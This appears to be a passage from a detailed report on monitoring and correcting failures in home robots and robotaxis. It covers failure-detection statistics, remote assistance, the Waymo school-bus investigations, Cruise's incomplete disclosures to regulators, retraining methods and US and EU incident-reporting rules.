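The guarantee fails when the new runs are not comparable with the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons this happens in service, including changed surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors. For example, in homes with dark floors, successful runs might cross the threshold 30% of the time. Each of those households would get 15 false alarms a day and soon ignore them. In other homes, the scores might shift downwards. The detector would then miss failures, and the drop in alarms would look like an improvement.

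*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions, so even in familiar homes it limits false alarms but not missed failures. The company should therefore track alarms home by home and have people review a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. It could also set a separate threshold for each home. Nineteen successful runs are enough for a 5% false-alarm limit, and a robot doing 50 tasks a day could collect them in a day, but someone would have to confirm that each run had succeeded.

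### Remote assistance as part of the system

Some alarms and requests for help go to remote assistants, who can also make mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. A company should therefore monitor its assistants' work as closely as it monitors its robots.

Teams of assistants need spare capacity because robots' requests arrive at random and vary in length. If 100 robots each make three requests an hour, averaging one minute each, they keep five assistants busy. With six assistants, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 35 seconds, and 59% of requests have to wait. With eight, the average wait falls to about three seconds. If requests rose by a fifth, six assistants would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

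**Delay.** An assistant may see an empty floor in a picture and tell the robot to continue. If the answer takes five seconds to arrive, a toddler walking at one metre a second could have covered five metres. The robot should discard answers that are too old and check the floor again before it moves. The company should track the slowest 5% of answers as well as the average.

The 100 robots would make 1,200 requests in four hours, so if remote assistants got 0.5% of them wrong, there would be six wrong answers a day. Robotaxis have the same weakness. In one Waymo incident, a remote assistant gave a mistaken answer about a school bus. A company can measure the error rate by mixing recorded cases with known answers into the requests. No answer should be able to override the robot's separate safety circuit.

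A robot that loses its connection while holding a glass should put the glass down before it waits for help. It should also store its log and send it after reconnecting, so the company has a record of what robots do when they are cut off. Engineers can test both behaviors by deliberately disconnecting a few robots in test homes.

### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Logs and people's reports both miss events, but a company can estimate how many from the overlap between them. Suppose in one month the logs show 40 cases of the gripper closing near a hand, people report 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The company knows of 58 separate cases.

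The logs contain 12 of the 30 cases that people reported, or 40%. If the logs also catch 40% of all cases, the 40 they found imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

About 42 cases therefore appeared in neither channel. The estimated rate over 120,000 running hours is one case per 1,200 hours, compared with one per 2,070 if the company counts only the known cases. Allowing for chance alone, the total could range from roughly 65 to 130 cases.

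Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It depends on several assumptions:

- **Both channels cover the same events.** They must use the same homes, dates and definition of a near miss.
- **Staff match the reports correctly.** If they recognised only nine of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 133.
- **The channels are independent.** A case in the logs must be no more and no less likely than any other to appear in people's reports.

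The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A dramatic near miss is likely to trigger the log and also upset someone enough to report it, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If people don't report a case because the app shows that the robot has already recorded it, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Both channels may also always miss some events, such as the robot dropping a coin unnoticed into a toy box, and the method cannot count those.

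Logs and people make a better pair of monitors than two software detectors because they usually miss events for different reasons. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combined a detector for inconsistent plans with one for unfamiliar internal features. On real robots, both missed some failures or caught them late because the policy's plans stayed consistent and its features looked familiar.

### The privacy cost of recording in homes

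A reviewer often needs video to tell a near miss from a false alarm, but the video may show children, visitors, medicines or a family argument. Sending it out of the home also creates a security risk. Feng and colleagues list the privacy-sensitive data sent between robot fleets and the cloud as one of the parts of the system that need protection.

*Event-triggered logging* reduces the amount of video saved. The 1,000 robots would produce 4,000 hours of footage a day if they saved everything, but only about 54 hours if they saved the half-minute before and after each of the 3,250 alarms in the earlier example. Three-quarters of those clips would show homes where nothing had gone wrong, so reducing false alarms protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time. But no video is saved of an event that triggers no alarm, so the company also needs random clips to find out what its detector misses.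 Saving a clip from one task in 1,000 would give it 50 a day.

*Local processing* protects privacy better. The robot analyses the video itself and sends only a count, such as how many times its moving arm came within 30 centimetres of a person. But reviewers can't check the count. If the software mistakes a person under a blanket for a cushion, the robot will report no close approaches, and nobody outside the home will know the count is wrong.

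Keeping recordings for only a short time limits what a thief or a curious employee could see, but some harms are discovered late. A parent may find tablets in the toy box three weeks after the robot put them there. If the robot deletes its video after a week, nobody can find out how it happened. Laws on incident reporting may also require the company to keep some records for longer.

A reasonable compromise would be to collect counts from every robot and keep encrypted video on the robot for 30 days. Short clips would leave the home only after a possible safety event, and random clips only with the household's separate consent. Reviewers could usually work with blurred faces, but blurring can hide whether someone was frightened or hurt.

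The company should also ask separately for permission to use video for training, as 1X appears to do with NEO's owners. If refusing that permission switched off all monitoring, the company would lose its evidence from the most privacy-conscious homes. Those may well include many families with young children, whose safety it most needs to check.

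## Tracing unexpected failures and changing the system

When a company finds a dangerous failure through monitoring, it has to work out the cause and change something so that the failure doesn't happen again. Suppose a parent finds a strip of tablets that the tidying robot put in the toy box. The company's response has nine steps.

| Step | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make people safe | A household that has removed the tablets and checked whether a child swallowed any | Staff ask about the robot before they ask about the child |
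| Limit or stop the fleet | An order that no robot picks up small objects | Managers wait for proof of the cause |
| Preserve evidence | Copies of the video, logs and software version, and the packet itself | The robot deletes its video on schedule |
| Reproduce the event | A test in which the robot makes the same mistake | The test room lacks something that mattered, such as dim evening light |
| Find the causes | An explanation of the robot's mistake, and of why the company had not foreseen it | The team stops at the first fault it finds |
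| Correct | A changed robot, procedure or operating limit | The change covers this packet and no other |
| Test the correction | Results on the original case, similar cases and old tasks | The team tests only the case it already knows |
| Release | A fleet with the correction installed | Some robots miss the update |
| Look for recurrence | A rate of similar events per hour of use | People stop reporting a problem they think is fixed |

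After an unexpected failure, the company should restrict the fleet before it knows the cause. Engineers may need weeks to find the cause, and until then every robot with the same software could make the same mistake. Some restrictions will prove unnecessary, but the company can easily lift them.

The team can work out how much testing a correction needs by measuring how often the robot repeats the mistake without it. If the robot picks up the packet in one run out of 20, an uncorrected robot has about a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without picking it up (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), so the team needs about 59 clean runs. If the team never reproduced the mistake, clean runs after the correction are very weak evidence that it worked.

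The cause is usually partly technical and partly organisational. The training data may have included no medicine packets, so the learned policy treated a shiny object on the floor as a toy. The company may also have excluded medicines from the robot's operating limits and relied on parents to keep them off the floor. Retraining on packets would fix only the technical part, and the robot could still put another object nobody thought of, such as a button battery, in the toy box.

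### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The fullest public record of such an investigation concerns Waymo's robotaxis. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has halted with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency, the federal road-safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's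 cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo first explained the incident by pointing to where the bus was standing, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*. The company also said it had already updated its software and had more updates coming.

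Waymo gave a fuller explanation in its December filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so this was an emergent failure, caused by combining the feature with the new predictions.

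Waymo's monitoring detected the problem. On 22 September it recorded a car slowing to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carrying on, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. The filing doesn't name the city, so it's unclear whether this was the Atlanta event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the fault. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent correction on 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

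### Austin's reports and the December recall

Most of the other reports came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. On 20 November the school district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents. In one, according to School Bus Fleet, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. Four days later an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused to stop.

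Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo had only begun installing it that day, and a car that passed a bus on 10 November may not have had it yet. But they do show that Waymo gave the assurance too early. The district's 20th citation, reported on 1 December, is stronger evidence of failure because every affected car had the correction by then.

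Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. They did not have to go back for repair, because they already had the November software and the filing added no further correction.

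In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by then, so at least eight had another cause or one Waymo had not yet established. Atlanta's schools later counted nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The August release cannot have caused any violations that happened before it.

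### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot order a recall, began its own investigation on 23 January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one incident almost step by step.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.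 In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's finding in its headline. The NTSB established that the answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it, but has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No", which could have depended on the pictures, the wording of the question, the training, the time available or something else. It also doesn't explain why the car needed to request help after correctly stopping, or whether the car's own view of the stop arms could have overridden the answer.

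The November correction may have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented the 12 January incident. It kept cars from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still, but in this case the car moved after a person told it that the signals were not active.

According to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026), violations continued on 14 January, beside a bus on a special-needs route, and on 25 March, and the NTSB added the March event to its investigation. By 20 January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). Waymo had also tested its software with the district's buses in December, and it worked with the district to test the stop arms' lighting patterns.

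### Waymo's defence and Koopman's criticism

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Peña defended Waymo by saying that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, that none of these incidents involved a collision, and that the cars do better around buses than human drivers. He noted that Austin had been recording more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year.

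Philip Koopman, the engineer who questioned the average driver as a benchmark, disagrees. *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives his rough estimate that the cars' record is perhaps ten times worse than people's. The dispute depends mainly on how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses. At 10,000 violations a year, human drivers would commit about 5,000 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in the same period, about 0.5% as many, so they did better than people only if they accounted for more than 0.5% of all encounters with Austin's stopped buses. If they accounted for 0.05%, Koopman's estimate is about right. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had met, but the answer is not public.

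Koopman's other main criticism doesn't depend on this comparison. He asks what should make a company stand down when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. Waymo could have paused at school hours, put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses. He also writes that two of Waymo's fixes failed, which is plausible if he counts the update it announced after Atlanta and the one in November. The December recall can't count as another failed fix.

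A pause at school hours in one city would have kept most of the robotaxi service and most of its benefit. Defenders could argue that robotaxis prevent far more injuries than school-bus violations are likely to cause, so taking them off the road would make people less safe. That is a reasonable argument against grounding the whole fleet for months, but it is much weaker against such a limited pause. Repetition also matters because Waymo's cars share software and can all make the same mistake across the city, whereas only 2% of the human drivers caught in Austin offend again, according to Koopman.

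### Was the problem solved by December 2026?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation, called a recall query, into whether the November 2025 correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to NHTSA's published entry. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA closed its first investigation the same week, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

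Although most of the incidents came after the correction, it may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the new investigation. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the correction at a constant weekly rate. A bare majority would mean that the rate fell by nearly three-quarters.

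Austin's published figures show the opposite pattern, with 19 incidents by 20 November 2025 and only about six known after that, so NHTSA has probably counted a dozen or more later incidents that Austin's tally is missing. Someone relying only on police citations would have thought the problem was closer to solved than it was.

Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. Austin's buses had recorded about six violations in the 14 or so school weeks before that, and at that pace they would have recorded about nine more in the following 21 school weeks. The chance of recording none would be about one in 8,000. But Waymo might have kept its cars away from bus stops, which would still protect children, or fewer buses might have had working cameras, which would only hide the violations.

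| Matter | Established | Still open in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | Waymo reported that it made cars set off again beside stopped buses | Why testing before release did not reveal this |
| November 2025 correction | Every affected car had it by 17 November, and violations continued | What caused the later incidents |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer before the car moved | Why the worker gave it, and the probable cause |
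| Since March 2026 | Waymo reports no citations | Whether the cars still pass stopped buses without a citation |

### Several causes behind one visible failure

At least two different sequences of events led driverless cars to pass buses that had their stop arms out, though the incidents look alike to a bystander. In the sequence Waymo reported, the car stopped or slowed and then moved to get out of the bus's way. On 12 January, a car moved after a person gave a wrong answer. A car could also fail to recognise the bus, for instance because a tree hides the stop arm, though no finding shows that this happened.

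If the August release had caused 60% of the incidents, correcting it perfectly would still have left the other 40%. The team would see a large improvement and might well announce that it had solved the problem. A simulated replay would support that claim if engineers replayed only the incidents they had already explained. An earlier recall of Waymo's software, over collisions with gates and chains, also covered more than one kind of fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes the collisions to how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded after detecting them.

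Each correction therefore needs evidence from the field. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. By the rule of three, two school weeks without a citation would have been enough to show that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold reduction would have taken about 18 school weeks without one. A company can and should install a correction long before it has that evidence, but until it does, it can truthfully say only that it has made a change and is watching the results. The temporary restrictions should stay in place until the evidence is in.

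Investigators also need detailed records to separate the causes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, is a useful guide to what to keep. For each incident, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, the exact software version, and footage of any remote assistance. It also asked for a reconstruction showing the car's planned path beside the paths it had predicted for others. Without those predictions, an engineer watching the Atlanta video would see only a car going round a bus. A home robot's maker needs equivalent records, such as where the policy predicted a child's hand would be when the gripper closed.

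### Five ways to correct a robot

**Tighter operating limits** are usually the fastest correction because they work before anyone understands the cause. A separate Waymo recall in 2026 concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a software fix, according to NHTSA's notice. The restriction means less business for the company and fewer trips for its customers, so people will press to lift it early.

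New hardware can remove a hazard whatever the software does. A tidying robot with a gripper too wide to pick up a strip of tablets can't put one in the toy box. But the maker has to fit the new part to every robot already sold, and a wide gripper may leave small toys on the floor.

**Changing a staff procedure** can address failures like the one on 12 January. A company could require two remote workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or let workers answer "can't tell" and keep the car still when they do. If the second worker can see the first's answer, they may copy it. The company can use the recorded cases that measure remote workers' error rate to check whether the new procedure lowers it.

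An explicit rule is easier to inspect than a learned behaviour. Waymo's November correction worked somewhat like one, since it prioritised staying still for the bus over keeping out of its way. But the rule applies only if the car recognises the bus and its signals. A home robot with a rule against picking up medicines would still pick up tablets if it classified them as a toy.

**Retraining** is the main choice when engineers can't describe the right behaviour in a rule, as with folding a shirt or grasping a wet cup. Its side effects are harder to predict than those of other corrections.

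### Learning from corrections and experience

Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops software for robots, published one of the best-known retraining methods in November 2025, in *π∗0.6*. The method, Recap, uses the robot's own attempts as well as people's corrections. It has five steps:

1. The robot starts with a learned policy trained mostly on demonstrations, in which people steered robots through tasks.
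2. It attempts a task by itself. When it is making a mistake, a person may take over by teleoperation and show it how to recover. Someone then labels the attempt a success or a failure.
3. Engineers train a second model, called a *value function*, to predict from any moment in an attempt how far the robot is from success.
4. They use these predictions to mark each of the robot's actions as better or worse than expected. They mark the person's corrections as good.
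5. They retrain the policy on all the data, including the bad actions, with the marks attached. In use, they instruct it to produce the kind of action marked as good.

The fourth step works roughly as follows. Let *V* be the value function's estimate, which is minus the number of steps the robot still needs. After *k* more steps, the *advantage* of what it did is

A = −k + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot needed 40 more steps to make a coffee, and ten steps later it needs 25. Then A = −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, because it is five steps further along than expected. If it instead drops the cup and needs 60, A = −10 − 60 + 40 = −30. The calculation helps engineers find when an attempt went wrong, even if the robot failed much later. An attempt that ends in failure also receives a large penalty.

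Physical Intelligence tested Recap on making espresso with a professional machine, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In a test aimed at one fault, the robot had to fold T-shirts with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time without further human corrections.

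The T-shirt result is the most relevant here because it shows that a team can remove a known fault with a manageable amount of practice. However, the result comes from the company itself, on a task where failure is harmless and easy to repeat. A robot can't safely practise 1,200 times when failure means dropping hot tea near a child. For such faults, a maker has to practise with dummies and cold water, then show that the result carries over to people.

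Success also has to be defined carefully for robots in homes. Recap penalizes every extra step, which rewards speed. Like the failure detectors, it can also treat a dangerous movement as good if the robot finishes its task, so a maker of home robots would have to count close approaches and rough contact as failures.

### Abilities lost in retraining

A retrained policy can get worse at things it used to do well. The same numbers in the policy affect many tasks, and training adjusts them to reduce mistakes on the training examples. If those examples all show medicine packets, the adjustments may spoil the robot's ability to pick up a picture book, because nothing in the training preserves it. Researchers call the severe form of this problem *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the problem, but protects only the skills that the old examples cover.

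*Regression tests* catch some of these losses. The team keeps a set of tests that earlier versions passed and runs them on every new version. After each failure, it adds a test that would detect the same failure in a later update. For school buses, the set should include a bus met from a side street, a bus that the car might be blocking, and a wrong answer from a remote worker. The team should run the tests on the whole system, because the new predictions might have passed every prediction test and still caused trouble with the older feature.

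Small regression tests are unreliable when the robot's success varies from run to run. Suppose it used to pick up books 95% of the time, and the team requires 19 successes in 20 runs. If retraining has lowered the true rate to 85%, the robot has about an 18% chance of passing. If the rate is still 95%, it has a 26% chance of failing. With 200 runs and a pass mark of 182, both probabilities fall to about 1%, but 200 runs for each of 100 tasks means 20,000 runs. Simulators make that many runs practical for driving, but much less so for tasks involving cloth, liquids or people.

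Retraining can remove an ability that nobody listed, and regression tests can't catch that loss. For example, a robot may have learned from its demonstrations to slow down near a sleeping dog, although no engineer asked for this or knew about it. If retraining removes this behavior, the team will probably find out only from near misses in homes, which is a good reason to release a retrained policy to only a few homes at first.

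### Humanoid failures that people know from video

The public knows of several humanoid failures mostly from short videos. At a festival in Tianjin, China, in February 2025, a humanoid made by Unitree lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised its hands to its head and fell backwards. In March 2026, a dancing humanoid scattered tableware at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, while staff tried to restrain it.

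Footage of the Tianjin robot shows it moving suddenly towards people. Many viewers described this as an attack, but the footage gives no evidence of intent. A similar movement could result from a quick step to keep balance after a stumble, a wrong command from an operator, a sensor fault or a bad movement from the policy. The organisers reportedly blamed a simple robot failure, which is consistent with almost all of these causes.

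The Miami video doesn't show whether a remote operator was removing a headset, though viewers often took the raised hands as proof. The gesture fits that explanation, and Tesla had used remote operators at an earlier event. A log of who or what was commanding the arms would quickly show whether an operator was in control. Haidilao said that its robot had not malfunctioned and that staff had brought it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. No outsider has published a check of that account. If it is accurate, the useful correction would be a minimum distance from tables and a stop control that staff can reach.

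There appears to be no public investigation report for any of the three incidents. A robotaxi developer can read the recall filing and the NTSB's preliminary report, then test its own cars for the same interaction between prediction and priority vehicles and test its remote workers with the same question. A humanoid maker that watches the Tianjin video learns that a robot can lurch at a crowd, but can't tell from it whether to test its balance software, radio link or operators.

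## Permits, incident reports and safety standards

Developers can study Waymo's school bus failures in detail because American law requires companies to report crashes and recalls. How much the public learns about a robot, and how soon, depends on who must approve a trial, what the company must report and how quickly, and who can stop the robot.

| Robot and place | Who approves a trial | What the company must report | Deadline | Who can stop it |
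|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, stage by stage | Collisions, hard braking, stranded cars, system failures and mileage | Safety defects on the day the federal regulator hears of them | The department, by restricting or suspending a permit |
| Driverless car, US federal rules | Nobody, if the car meets federal vehicle standards | Crashes | Five days if severe, otherwise the following month | The road-safety regulator NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
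| Home robot, US | No federal body | Hazardous defects and risks of serious injury | 24 hours | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, usually through a negotiated recall |
| Surgical robot, US | Generally the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics board | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | The FDA |
| Home robot, EU | Usually nobody | Accidents that kill or seriously harm, and serious risks | Without undue delay | National market surveillance authorities |

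### California's successive permits

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that a robotaxi operator needs separate authority from the California Public Utilities Commission, and that the new rules don't change the commission's requirements.

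The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark of 3.77. That much driving will expose common faults, but most of the evidence about injuries must come from the safety case, which the department may ask outside experts to review.

The rules also require legal approval for several steps of a rollout. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs new approval before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, changes its operating hours, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. For an ordinary car, the company must drive at least 25,000 test miles for the new application.

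That list omits two important changes, so a company needs no new application to add cars or to install new software that alters none of the listed items. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which made cars start moving again beside stopped school buses, would probably not have needed approval even under the 2026 rules.

The company must tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when it will start and what hours it will operate, but it doesn't need their consent. Chicago's council, by contrast, can end the city's pavement robot pilot by declining to renew it.

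The state can cut the size of a fleet, shrink its area or hours, bar driving in certain weather, or require a test driver on board. It can also suspend a permit at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information, and asking for a hearing does not delay the suspension. The smaller measures are useful because a regulator who can only shut down a whole service may wait too long to act.

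Emergency officials can act faster by declaring an area closed, which requires the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. They need this power because driverless cars have interfered with police and other first responders. NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of such interference in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

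NHTSA does not normally approve cars before sale, so it relies heavily on what companies tell it afterwards. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to companies the agency has named and served. They must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.

A crash must be reported within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day deadline also applies to driverless car crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Other driverless car crashes must be reported by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit another vehicle.

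The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The company therefore cannot delay its report by investigating first.

The 2025 amendments reduced the burden on companies by abolishing a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and adding the damage threshold for minor ones. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the amended order unchanged and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Most of the 14 public comments supported continued reporting. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reports essential to the agency's work.

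NHTSA declined to collect near misses or total mileage, and said its crash-reporting order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Its crash counts therefore can't show whether one company's cars are safer than another's. California does collect mileage and hard-braking events, but only for cars in California. NHTSA also says that companies sometimes confused driverless systems with driver-assistance systems in earlier reports to the agency.

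The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not require a report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media instead.

Federal regulators are also experimenting with staged approval. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. It covers parts of eight vehicle standards, including those on windscreen wiping and rear visibility, and allows up to 2,500 cars a year for two years. Zoox still needs state permits. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the technology matures.

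### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

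Cruise's monitoring worked, in that the car recorded the dragging and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to review its conduct. Cruise's staff intended to play the full video without explaining it, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency.

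Cruise reported to NHTSA quickly, but its first written reports also left out the most important fact, the dragging. Companies were then reporting under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which still had the one-day deadline.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. For three weeks before the suspension, other cars with the same fault had carried passengers while the state lacked information that might have led it to act sooner.

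Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise later admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties, a small sum for a company of its size: $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits and public trust hurt Cruise far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service. Under NHTSA's current order, fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series, so the agency could impose much larger penalties than it did on Cruise.

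The 2026 rules would not guarantee that the public learned of a similar event. California requires a recorder that captures at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian afterward. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a federal report confidential: the narrative, the version of the automated system, and whether the car was within its operating limits. The company would describe dragging in the narrative, so a reader of the public data might see only that a car had hit a pedestrian.

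### Home robots and the Consumer Product Safety Commission

An American company can sell a household robot without a federal permit. After the sale, the company must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company isn't sure whether it has to report, it may normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

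A robot's maker may have to report a fault even if nobody has been hurt, for example if a tidying robot puts medicine tablets in a toy box. But the maker decides, at least initially, whether there is anything to report. It could argue that medicines were outside the robot's operating limits and that the parent had misused the robot. NHTSA's order leaves less room for such arguments because it lists easily identified events, such as an airbag opening.

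The duty also fits poorly with robots that change after sale. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, writes that the commission designed its frameworks for products that change little after they leave the factory, and that it has acknowledged in its own reporting the problem with products that learn from their users. The commission has no mandatory standard for consumer robots that use AI.

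Suppose an update in March makes the tidying robot's gripper close too early, and another in April corrects it. An inspector who buys a robot in May will not find the fault. The maker may still have had to report the fault, but it has no general duty to announce each retrained policy or to tell the commission how many hours each version ran. If the fault produced 200 near misses and no injuries, the maker might decide it was an ordinary bug and not report it.

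A report to the commission may not help other makers quickly either. The law generally keeps such reports confidential until the company agrees to a remedy or the commission takes formal action. The commission also usually has to let the company comment before it names a product. Anyone can report harm or a risk of harm on the commission's website, SaferProducts.gov, and the public can read those reports. A cleaner or visitor could use it, though they would rarely know the robot's software version.

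### Surgical robots and reports without exposure

Medical regulators have collected reports on robots for much longer. Makers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so the reports include many near misses. Hospitals have reporting duties too, so the FDA doesn't depend entirely on the maker.

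*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013 and found 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Most of these reports would not exist if reporting had been required only when someone was hurt or killed.

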